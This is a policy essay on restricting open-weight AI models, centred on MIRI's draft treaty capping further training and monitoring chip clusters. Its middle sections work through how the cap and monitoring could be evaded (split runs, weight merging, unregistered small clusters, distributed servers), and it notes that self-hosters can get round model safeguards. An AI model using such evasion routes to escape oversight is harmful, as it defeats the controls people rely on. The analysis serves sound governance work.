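Under a possession ban, everyone with a copy of the weights would have to delete it. Companies would have to search their servers and backups. Some people would not know they had a copy, because an app can include a model. A fair law would therefore punish only those who knowingly kept one. The law would also need exceptions for the police and for researchers who test dangerous models.

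Investigators who have a disk can identify a model on it fairly reliably unless the owner has encrypted the disk, but finding the disk is harder. In the *Public Safety* chapter of its 2024 review of open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration warned that altered models may be difficult to monitor or control unless someone uploads them publicly. A possession ban would probably work best against companies, where an employee or auditor might report a breach, and against people the police were already investigating for something else.

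The ban would also not cover remote use. A firm in London could delete its copy of K3 and use the model over the internet on a server in Beijing without possessing any weights. Unless the treaty also banned that use, some customers would move to foreign providers, which could read their requests.

The closest parallel to a possession ban is in Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025. The bill would criminalise making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an AI tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The House of Commons passed it in June 2025, and the House of Lords was still examining it at the start of 2026.

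The British definition includes electronic information as well as programs, so a file of fine-tuned weights can qualify. But someone must have made or adapted the tool for this purpose, so a general image model does not qualify just because a criminal could misuse it. Prosecutors therefore don't need a list of hashes, because they can use the training images, the file's title or the seller's advertisement as evidence.

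K3 would rarely provide such evidence, because a treaty would ban the model for what it can do, while most people who have it use it for ordinary work. The British offence is a good precedent for banning versions that people have trained for a criminal purpose, but a much weaker one for banning a general model.

### What supporters hope to gain

Supporters of a ban can argue that it would reduce the use of a model even if some copies remained. Most people get models from large sites that also explain how to run them. If those sites removed a model, people would have to find a copy elsewhere, trust that it contained no malware and set it up with little public help. Some would give up, but estimating how many would require evidence from past takedowns.

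Compressed versions may matter more than the original. Few people can run the full K3 at home, so a ban that stopped others from publishing compressed versions would keep many people from running it, even if thousands of copies of the original survived. This argument is weaker because some compressed versions are already in circulation, and cheaper hardware will weaken it further.

A ban that covered commercial services could also end them in member states. Large companies would be unlikely to build products on a prohibited model, and programmers would have less reason to maintain the software that runs it.

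A ban would also give prosecutors legal grounds to act against people who keep spreading a model. If someone repeatedly posted K3 with its safeguards removed, prosecutors would only have to prove the distribution, whereas without a ban they may have to connect that person to some other crime.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* gives two security arguments for restrictions. They could make models trained on biological data harder to get, and so raise the barrier to making biological weapons. They could also limit hostile countries' ability to build on American models. Both arguments are better suited to unpublished weights, since a hostile government probably has a copy of anything useful that is already public. The tiered system that Özcan and colleagues propose is also better suited to unpublished weights. It would restrict access where there is a credible threat of misuse, but it mainly concerns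 decisions about release.

In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting weights at that time, or to rule out restrictions in future. Models have become much more capable since, so its finding that the evidence didn't justify restrictions is out of date as a judgement of today's risks.

The main difficulty for supporters of a ban is that the people it deters most easily are often those with the least harmful plans. A student who wanted help with programming will use another model, while a criminal group may already have K3 or be willing to spend a week looking for it. A ban is more useful against people who would misuse a model on impulse or who lack the skill to find and run a copy. The share of the danger that comes from these people depends on the kind of misuse and probably differs between fraud and biological weapons.

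American law may also limit how Congress could implement such a treaty. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights as speech, but that restricting their open release would still be a prior restraint.

### Two American plans from 2024

The consultancy Gladstone AI wrote an action plan for the US State Department in February 2024. The plan's summary, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), proposes a federal agency to license advanced AI, criminal and civil liability, and later an international agency and joint controls on the supply chain. The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*, which draws on a report in TIME, adds that the plan recommended banning publication of advanced models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. This comes closest to a ban on redistribution, since posting a mirror could also count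 as publication, but it would not require anyone to delete a copy.

The plan measures safety by "breakout time", the time someone starting from scratch would need to train a model as good as the best existing one. Harris and colleagues give the example of rules that would keep this at eighteen months or more for a model equivalent to GPT-4. This target is irrelevant for any model with a published equivalent, because someone who can download the equivalent doesn't need to train one.

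The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, turned the plan's section on licensing and liability into a draft law, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024). *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading by the blogger thezvi (2024), describes separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment. These applied to "high-concern" systems, which had dangerous capabilities or were near the frontier. A weights permit allowed its holder to possess one particular set of weights. Under the draft, using or improving a frontier model without a permit was a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year. Training one after officials had refused a permit was a felony.

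The draft came close to banning possession of new models without a licence, but it had a grandfather clause for existing systems. It required officials to weigh the benefits of open development against the risk that an open model might be impossible to withdraw, and it forbade automatic refusals. thezvi doubted that any high-concern open model could honestly pass, because the other criteria included plans for tracing the model, monitoring it and shutting it down if necessary.

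Neither version of the draft became law. The second, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), kept the permits but based them on independent private audits.

### The dispute over models that were already public

In January 2024 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued that several AI safety groups had proposed rules that would have outlawed the open release of models people were already using. The writer was challenging a common reassurance that AI safety groups wanted to restrict only a few future models.

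The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had suggested special requirements for any model that used 10^23 FLOP in training, had 80 billion weights or scored above 70 per cent on MMLU. 1a3orn argued that no open-weight model could meet these requirements. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The usual approximation, 6 × weights × training tokens, gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than eight times the compute threshold.

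Another was The Future Society, a think tank that wanted providers of models in a similar range to be able to retract them after deployment, which is impossible with published weights. 1a3orn also cited an interview in which the Center for AI Policy proposed barring developers from openly releasing models trained with more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That would have prevented the open release of Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates.

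These examples support the claim that Meta could not lawfully have released Llama 2 if such rules had been in force, but they do not show that a law passed in 2024 would have made people delete it. Someone could think that blocking the release would have been a serious mistake without believing that anyone intended to force people to delete the model.

The Center for AI Policy had already answered much of this criticism in August 2023, when it announced its launch on the forum LessWrong. 1a3orn and others commenting on the announcement (Center for AI Policy, 2023) attacked its proposed definition of frontier AI, which included models trained on more than a trillion tokens. One commenter found 3,276 models on Hugging Face by searching for "Llama-2" and interpreted the proposal as putting them all under government review.

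Thomas Larsen, then director of the Center for AI Policy, replied that the group would exempt existing open models, and agreed that withdrawing them was "intractable". He also dropped the token criterion. The grandfather clause in the 2024 draft was consistent with his promise. The group's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* later rejected a critic's claim that the draft would make all open-source projects track their users.

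In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored a Californian bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies of their models they controlled, but not copies held by others. The bill therefore did not demand an impossible recall of published weights, though it was not a direct reply to 1a3orn. The governor vetoed it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a milder account of the movement, describing most safety organisations as quietly neutral on open weights. It says that the few whose proposals are incompatible with open weights treat the loss of open models as collateral damage. This account is about the organisations' motives, so it does little to weaken 1a3orn's point about the effects of their proposals.

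The 2023 exchange also exposed a gap in the promised exemption. Larsen had set the MMLU threshold at 70 per cent because Llama 2 scored 68.9, and people who wanted a weaker model could use that one. A commenter pointed out that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70. Larsen cared about such improvements because, if governments halted AI progress worldwide, people might still reach much more dangerous systems by building on the best open model.

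## Allowing use but capping further training

A treaty could also let everyone keep using old models and limit only how much further anyone may train them. That would address Larsen's worry about people building on the best open model, without requiring anyone to delete copies.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement along these lines for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring.

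None of the draft's fifteen articles prohibits hosting, sharing or keeping the weights of an existing model. If the draft took effect on 1 January 2028, Hugging Face could still offer Kimi K3, and people could still compress and run it. The restrictions begin when someone trains it further.

### Three bands of training

Under Article II of the draft, a training run is any computation that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning. Writing a better prompt doesn't count, because it leaves the weights unchanged. The article divides training into pre-training, the first large run in which a model learns general patterns from a huge dataset, and post-training, which is everything after it. Any training of a model created before the agreement entered into force also counts as post-training.

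Article IV sets the limits. For an old model they create three bands:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train the model without telling the authorities.
- Between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, the government must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the run is illegal.

A new model gets more room, because its pre-training may use up to 10^24 FLOP.

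Training compute is roughly 6 × weights × tokens. By that estimate, someone training the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights, could use about 24 billion tokens before reaching the first limit and about 240 billion before reaching the second. Most fine-tuning uses far less than either, so ordinary users would rarely notice the cap.

The rules for the middle band are much stricter. Suppose a hospital group in Brazil wants to train K3 on medical records, using 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The Technical Body would receive the training code and an estimate of the compute, and its staff would have supervised access to the records. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the data centre in person. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and either country could refuse permission. During the run, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the partly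 trained model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

The Technical Body could authorise exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considers safe, but the United States and China could each veto them. To adapt a publicly available model, a Brazilian hospital, for example, would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments.

### Why old models get the lower limit

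Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so the drafters judged that a treaty could not feasibly prevent people from using these models but could prevent large modifications. (The count includes closed models, and it must be higher now.)

These models were trained with more compute than the agreement would allow for a new model. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A post-training run at the cap would add 2 to 2.5 per cent to those totals. If old models had the same limit as new ones, a single run could add 20 to 25 per cent.

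The drafters cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what already exists.

MIRI's cap is fixed at 10^23 FLOP, whereas the EU's threshold for a modified model is a third of the original model's training compute. For gpt-oss-120B, that is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or seventeen times MIRI's cap. The EU test would let people make larger changes to larger models, the opposite of what a treaty focused on the most capable models needs. A fixed cap avoids this, though 10^23 FLOP may still improve one model more than another.

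The drafters also assumed that running these models unchanged was tolerable. They were judging the models of August 2025, and that judgement may not hold for the models that are public when a treaty takes effect.

### What the extra sentence in Article II prevents

Developers often publish a "base" version of a model, which has been pre-trained but hasn't had the later training that turns it into an assistant. Suppose a company downloads a base model with 70 billion weights and trains it on another trillion tokens of general text. By the usual approximation, this takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

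Without the extra sentence, the company could argue that it was resuming the model's pre-training, which may use up to 10^24 FLOP. The sentence counts any further training of an old model as post-training, so the run is more than four times over the cap.

The sentence covers every old model, however small. Someone with an old model trained on 10^21 FLOP may add no more than 10^23 FLOP in one run, but could train a new model from scratch with ten times as much. This is odd but fairly harmless, since starting over wastes only the small amount of compute used to train the old model.

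Article IV also differs slightly from the drafters' notes, which describe the 10^23 FLOP limit as meant for models that predate the agreement. The article applies the limit to every post-training run, so a new model could have 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and would then face the same cap as K3.

The draft doesn't make clear when a model has been "created". Suppose Moonshot is halfway through a run on 31 December 2027 and has used 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the unfinished model already exists in the treaty's sense, Moonshot may add only 10^23 FLOP in the next run. If it doesn't, Moonshot may add 6 × 10^23 FLOP before reaching the limit for new models. A short definition could settle this, for instance by treating any weights saved before the agreement took effect as an old model.

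Using the date of entry into force as the cutoff also brings back the rush to finish models before the deadline. A model finished in December 2027 with 10^26 FLOP would have used about a hundred times the training compute that a member state could lawfully allow for any later general model.

The relevant date is also when the model was created, whereas the exemptions discussed earlier mostly depend on when it was published. No article in the draft forbids a company from keeping an old model private until 2030 and then releasing its weights. The number of published old models could therefore keep growing under the agreement, and a newly released one could be more capable than any published before it. Preventing this would require a ban on publishing old models that were still private when the agreement began.

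### The 16-chip rule

People can train K3 in private, so the agreement monitors chips to detect large training runs. Article V covers any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if they work on a task together, or if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second.

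Owners would have to keep such clusters in declared facilities. They could still use the chips to run old models, but inspectors would check that nobody was using them for prohibited training. Cameras and measurements of electricity use would help. Slower cables between the chips would also help, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a model does. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. A cloud company could therefore offer K3 to thousands of customers, but under inspection.

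Smaller clusters could stay where they were, without monitors. Using them for a training run above the cap would still be illegal, but the authorities would have to find out some other way. The protection then depends on how long an illegal run would take on 16 chips.

An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of this capacity, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then manage

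16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

Dividing 10^22 by that rate gives about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the next limit takes 73 days, and reaching the highest takes two years. The table gives the times for other clusters on the same assumptions. It also shows when the drafters expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
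|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 11.7 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |

Eight-bit arithmetic is faster but doesn't loosen the limits. The draft counts the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so each 8-bit operation counts in full. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same 16 chips would need about 146 days to reach 10^23 operations.

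### Ten weeks on unmonitored chips

In their notes, the drafters justify the 16-chip line with two of these figures. People could reach the reporting threshold on undeclared chips in a week, but reaching the prohibited level would take two years, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical". That is true for a new model, but the prohibited level for an old model is ten times lower, so someone with 16 H100s could reach it in about ten weeks.

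Ten weeks is an ordinary length for a project. The chip rule would stop most hobbyists from exceeding the cap on an old model, because they don't have half a million dollars of hardware. It would do much less to stop a company or a well-funded criminal group.

Scher and colleagues say the threshold might have to fall to eight chips, which would double the time needed for 10^23 FLOP to 146 days. For 10^23 FLOP to take two years, as 10^24 does now, the threshold would have to be about 1.6 H100s. That would subject many small laboratories and some serious hobbyists to inspection. It would also be very hard to enforce, since the drafters expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

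Memory limits provide some extra protection for the largest models. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes. K3's weights alone take up 1.56 terabytes, and training needs much more. But the rule counts only computing speed. Nvidia's H200 computes as fast as an H100 and holds 141 gigabytes, so 16 of them could at least load the full model. People can also save memory by training a small add-on to a compressed copy. Memory limits therefore make K3 harder to train but hardly affect the training of smaller models.

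The first months would be the riskiest. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the threshold, but the drafters say in their appendix that they expect the smallest of these clusters to be registered only in the second year. Anyone with an undeclared cluster could start training on the first day, because they would already have the weights. A cluster of 100 chips would pass 10^23 FLOP in under twelve days, while the drafters expect authorities to take up to a hundred days to register it.

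Scher and colleagues would reduce this risk by having governments track clusters before the agreement begins, especially those with more than 10,000 chips. This helps most with large clusters, which are already the easiest to find. For small ones, the cap on further training of old models would at first depend mainly on voluntary compliance.

### Many small runs on one model

Article IV limits each training run. It doesn't add up successive runs on the same model, which leaves two ways around the cap.

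In the middle band, a developer could give K3 ten separate runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, for a total of 9 × 10^23. Each run would be under the cap, but each would also need approval, and inspectors could refuse if they saw repeated requests to train the same model. This gap is tolerable as long as the inspectors keep good records.

Nobody has to report a training run below 10^22 FLOP. A run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP takes 16 chips about six and a half days. Twelve of these runs in a row would take 79 days and bring the unreported total to 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the cap.

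An inspector could argue that the twelve runs were one, because the draft defines a training run as "any computational process" that optimises a model's weights and expressly includes some methods that work in stages. This argument would probably succeed against one company that had planned all twelve runs. It would be much weaker if twelve strangers had each downloaded the previous person's version, improved it a little and posted the result, which is already a normal way to work with open models.

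The draft does address splitting for chips. Article V forbids owners from breaking up a cluster or rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring. An equivalent rule for training could count all the training anyone had done on a model since the agreement took effect. Trainers in the middle band would then have to declare the model's history. The rule would be hard to apply below that band because a weights file contains no reliable record of how much training produced it, and someone who downloaded a model in good faith might not know that the allowance was nearly used up.

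Some changes to a model may not count as training. For example, averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions takes very little computation and arguably optimises nothing. Twenty people could each train a copy of K3 with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and someone could then merge the copies this way. The merged model would draw on 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, although merging usually keeps only part of what each version learned.

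Developers could also use an old model to generate training data for a new one. The new model would fall under the higher limit, because nobody had trained the old model further. Inspectors could stop this in larger runs by leaving the method off the approved list, which covers ways of generating data. Article VIII also restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds or to build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The restriction might deter a laboratory from perfecting such methods, but it wouldn't do much about methods that are already known.

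### When nobody knows who did the training

Suppose that in March 2028 an anonymous account uploads a version of K3 that is far better than the original at breaking into computer systems. The agreement requires each government to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from exceeding the cap, so the first task is to find out where the training took place.

Hugging Face's records might lead to a person, or only to a rented server in a third country. Investigators would also have to show that the training run was over the limit. Comparing the file with the original would reveal that someone had changed the weights, but not how much computing it took, because a short run with large adjustments can change them more than a long run with small ones. If investigators could not establish where the run took place or how large it was, they could not show that any government had breached the treaty.

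Challenge inspections would seldom help. They need the agreement of both the United States and China, no country has to accept more than twenty a year, and inspectors must know where to go. The draft's protections for whistleblowers are more promising when a company breaks the cap, because its employees may object and report the training run, whereas someone working alone has no colleagues who could report it.

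Even if the police found the trainer, the model would remain online. A government that discovers an illegal run must report and halt it, but this run ended before the upload. No article requires Hugging Face to remove the result or forbids others to copy it. A treaty that capped training would therefore need a hosting ban for versions made in breach of the cap. Such a ban would disturb fewer people than one on K3 itself, since nobody would have built a business on the illegal version yet. Enforcers would have the same difficulty recognising altered copies, and they would also have to prove that the version was illegal.

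Article II of the draft also counts unauthorised development that exceeds the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. Taken literally, this includes a company that used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to make K3 better at customer service. Article XII allows states to respond to such attempts with "Protective Actions", which can include cyberattacks and military strikes on hardware. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and a strike over a customer service model would clearly fail those tests. But the accusing state wouldn't have to prove what the company intended, so its case could rest heavily on a compute figure that nobody can determine from the finished model.

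### Four versions of the proposal

An earlier version appeared in September 2025 as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft has the same sentence about old models and the same three thresholds. Its limit of 16 chips was twice the number the book had called clearly safe.

For old models, the two drafts differ mainly in who grants permission. The September draft would have created an International Superintelligence Agency, whose fifteen-member council would decide most matters by majority vote. A medium-sized run could go ahead if the agency didn't respond within thirty days, though the agency could extend that period. The September draft had no list of approved techniques. The November draft replaced the agency with a smaller coordinating body, gave the United States and China control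 of the council, and required written approval from both countries' inspectors. The Brazilian hospital would have found it easier to get permission under the September draft.

The September draft restricted research on any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, including post-training, and on training methods suited to consumer hardware. This could easily have covered a researcher looking for a more efficient way to fine-tune K3 on a desktop machine. The November text restricts research only if it would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. That allows more of this work, but leaves more room for dispute about what is restricted.

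Two shorter versions followed in 2026, and both leave out the sentence about old models. MIRI's *Summary*, from May, lists all three thresholds, including the ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, but doesn't say that all training of an old model counts as post-training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version in July under the same title as the full report. Its main text gives only the limits of 10^22 and 10^24, so readers could think that anyone may train K3 up to the higher limit. Since Scher and colleagues refer readers there to the full report for the articles themselves, the omission looks like the result of shortening the text rather than a change of policy.

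### Objections and the drafters' replies

One online commenter thought someone might be able to build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. If so, MIRI's thresholds would be far too high, and no government could enforce a low enough one. The commenter wanted a plan that didn't depend on enforcing a threshold that low.

Scher and colleagues accept the general problem, citing an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. The estimate doesn't show that post-training improves at that rate, but if it did, a run of 10^23 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10^23 today. They also warn that a major innovation in the use of fine-tuning could threaten the agreement with little notice.

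Their answer is to restrict research as well as training, and to let the head of the Technical Body lower the thresholds immediately. The change lasts thirty days unless the United States and China agree to keep it. This is a reasonable response to gradual progress but a poor one to the commenter's scenario, because old models and the known methods for training them would already be everywhere, and a lower threshold would apply to machines that nobody monitors.

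Another critic asked why a superpower would give up so much of its power, and called the idea of regulating countries outside the agreement politically wild. One of the drafters replied that they were imagining a world where at least some leaders were already very worried about superintelligence. Countries in that world could join and get access to chips to run existing models, or they could stay out, go without that access, and risk having members disrupt their AI projects.

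In this reply, access to old models is part of the reward for joining. This is an advantage over a possession ban, which would take them away from everyone. But the reward is limited, because a country outside the agreement could still download K3 and run a compressed copy on a few desktop machines. Joining would mainly give a country the capacity to serve old models to millions of people and the hardware to replace worn-out chips.

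A country that leaves the treaty must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, so that it can no longer train or deploy systems above the thresholds. DeepSeek-R1 is above the thresholds, but its weights would stay in the country, and people could still run it on whatever small machines they had.

Scher and colleagues also consider the complaint that their plan is too lenient because it does not destroy the chips. A government that broke the agreement could move quickly, starting from the best existing model. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such an attempt by a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep them so that people could keep benefiting from existing AI, and they concede that they may not have struck the best balance.

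## Controlling the chips that run published models, or preparing for misuse

The training cap leaves people free to run old models as they are, which is tolerable only while nobody can cause a catastrophe just by running one. If a published model makes that possible, rules about hosting or further training come too late, because many people already have everything they need. Governments could still control the hardware that runs the model, or accept that the copies exist and make society harder to attack.

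### When running a model is enough

Scher and colleagues write that if running a trained model (inference) could cause catastrophic harm, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. The same would apply to a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because it could find more efficient training methods and so make limits on hardware less effective.

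Their own draft is less strict because, as of August 2025, they were not sure existing models were capable enough that using them would bring superintelligence much closer.

The judgement matters because inspectors can detect training far more easily than dangerous inference. Slow cables hold back training, but they don't help detect dangerous inference, because a request for help with forbidden research uses the same chips and cables as a request for help with homework. A person or a program has to examine the content to tell them apart. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies already screen requests, for signs of work on biological weapons, for example, but they don't know how comprehensive this screening is. They expect monitoring to get harder and more expensive as models improve, and perhaps to become impossible.

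### Published models since August 2025

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading closed model released in August 2025, scores 150.0. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the two are best treated as equals. So within about eight months, anyone could download a model roughly as capable as one of the best that existed when the drafters made their judgement.

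A 29 May 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of the best open-weight models since January at four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months and about 7 points.

Other tests give somewhat different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis to find when a closed model first reached each open model's score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with American models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covered only hacking. The table shows which closed model GLM-5.2 matched in each comparison.

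| Comparison | Closed model matched | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Open models can be much less capable than closed ones even when they trail by only a short time. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60. The gap may also widen. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that CAISI's assessment of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, found open models falling further behind the American frontier. AISI found that open models were catching up in hacking, where they had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. But it warned that this result doesn't predict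 whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged 76.2, as The Decoder reported. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

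The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run real network would be harder to attack.

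These figures understate how useful K3 is to a criminal compared with a closed model. The testers switched off the American companies' safeguards to measure full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Even if an open model has better safeguards, people who host it themselves can get round them, as CAISI notes in its full report on GLM-5.2.

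The drafters' judgement of August 2025 no longer describes the models that people can download, though its conclusion may still be right. Being good at breaking into networks is different from being good at AI research, and none of these tests measures how much a model would speed up work towards superintelligence. Programming is closer to that work, and K3 was only a few points behind the leaders on DeepSWE, a programming test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 published tests, though Moonshot had chosen the tests. The institutes' assessment also predates K3.1 Pro. Before signing, negotiators would need a new assessment of the strongest published models that tests research ability directly.

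They couldn't replace that assessment with a threshold for training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, only 18 per cent more. Yet K2.5 scores 148.2 and gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, a difference almost as large as the average gap between open and closed models.

### A trillion weights on eight chips

Suppose the new assessment finds that some published models are too dangerous to run freely. The treaty's inspectors would start with the large clusters they already watch, but a strong model doesn't need a large cluster. The memory that its weights take up, in bytes, is

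M = P × b / 8,

where P is the number of weights and b is the number of bits that store each one. A model with one trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold 640, which leaves 140 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. Eight chips are half the number that an owner may keep unmonitored under MIRI's draft.

They could also do a good deal of work. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Moonshot's original K2, for example, had about a trillion weights and used 32 billion at a time. At roughly two operations per active weight, each token takes 6.4 × 10^10 operations. Eight H100s can perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the model used only a tenth of that, it would process some 12,000 tokens a second, or about a billion a day. AISI allowed each attempt at its simulated network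 100 million tokens, so one server could make about ten attempts a day. (This is a rough estimate, since long tasks need more memory and would slow the server down.)

Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion weights according to TechInformed. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than sixteen H100s can hold. Twelve H200s, which have more memory each, could hold even the full-size files, but the draft would count them as twelve H100-equivalents because it measures only speed.

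Scher and colleagues chose speed because it matters more than memory for training, which they wanted to limit. A rule about inference would also need a memory limit. They consider lowering the existing threshold to eight chips, but that wouldn't cover the trillion-weight model, since the draft applies only to clusters above the threshold. A memory limit of, say, 500 gigabytes still wouldn't have covered the three desktop machines that ran the smallest version of K3, since those machines have a combined 384 gigabytes.

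### What inspectors could control

Hardware controls would work best against dangers that require many chips. A project that used a published model to automate AI research would probably run thousands of copies at once, which is much easier in a large data centre. The controls would help less against someone trying to break into one company's network, who may need only a single server.

A determined group could spread its copies of a model over a hundred small servers. If the servers worked on a task together, the draft would count them as one cluster, and the group would be breaking the rules. But inspectors would struggle to notice, because the copies can share results over an ordinary internet connection.

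Inspectors could first check which models the operator of a monitored data centre runs. Article VII of the draft lets them rerun a sample of the jobs an operator has declared and compare the results. If a cloud company says it is serving K3, a rerun should reveal whether it has secretly substituted a stronger model, but not whether its customers' purposes were acceptable.

The treaty could require companies that run published models for customers to pass every request through an approved filter. Members would have to agree on what the filter blocks, which could be difficult for the United States and China, and each might suspect the other of using the filter to collect business secrets. The filter would also make mistakes, because a security engineer testing her own company's network asks a model many of the same questions as an attacker. If the filter blocked both, defenders would lose a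 useful tool, while attackers could still run the model on private servers.

The draft allows for devices that let the coalition disable chips remotely if it can't verify compliance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while less secure ones would take months. They hope engineers could then fit the devices to existing chips within one or two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. The devices would also not reach small, unregistered clusters.

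The drafters point out that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already rely on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. This is a fair precedent for watching buildings and equipment, but the cameras that confirm nobody has moved a container of uranium can't show what a customer asked a model to do. Inference control would therefore intrude much further into ordinary business than nuclear inspection does. Hospitals, law firms and armies would object the most, and some of them run open models to keep their data private.

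A government could order the chips that run published models to be turned off, but that would end every useful service they provide. Less drastically, the coalition could use its power under Article VI to limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Chips typically last only a few years in use, so this would slowly reduce the number available to run old models. The limit would not prevent better compression, which lets people run the same model on fewer chips.

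### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should use the time before an AI ability becomes widely available to prepare, instead of trying to prevent its spread indefinitely. She called this time an "adaptation buffer". The cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls over time, so an ability that only one or two companies have today will later be available to many people.

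Bernardi and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage. Against automated fraud, for instance, a bank could delay large transfers to new accounts, train staff to recognise cloned voices and refund victims.

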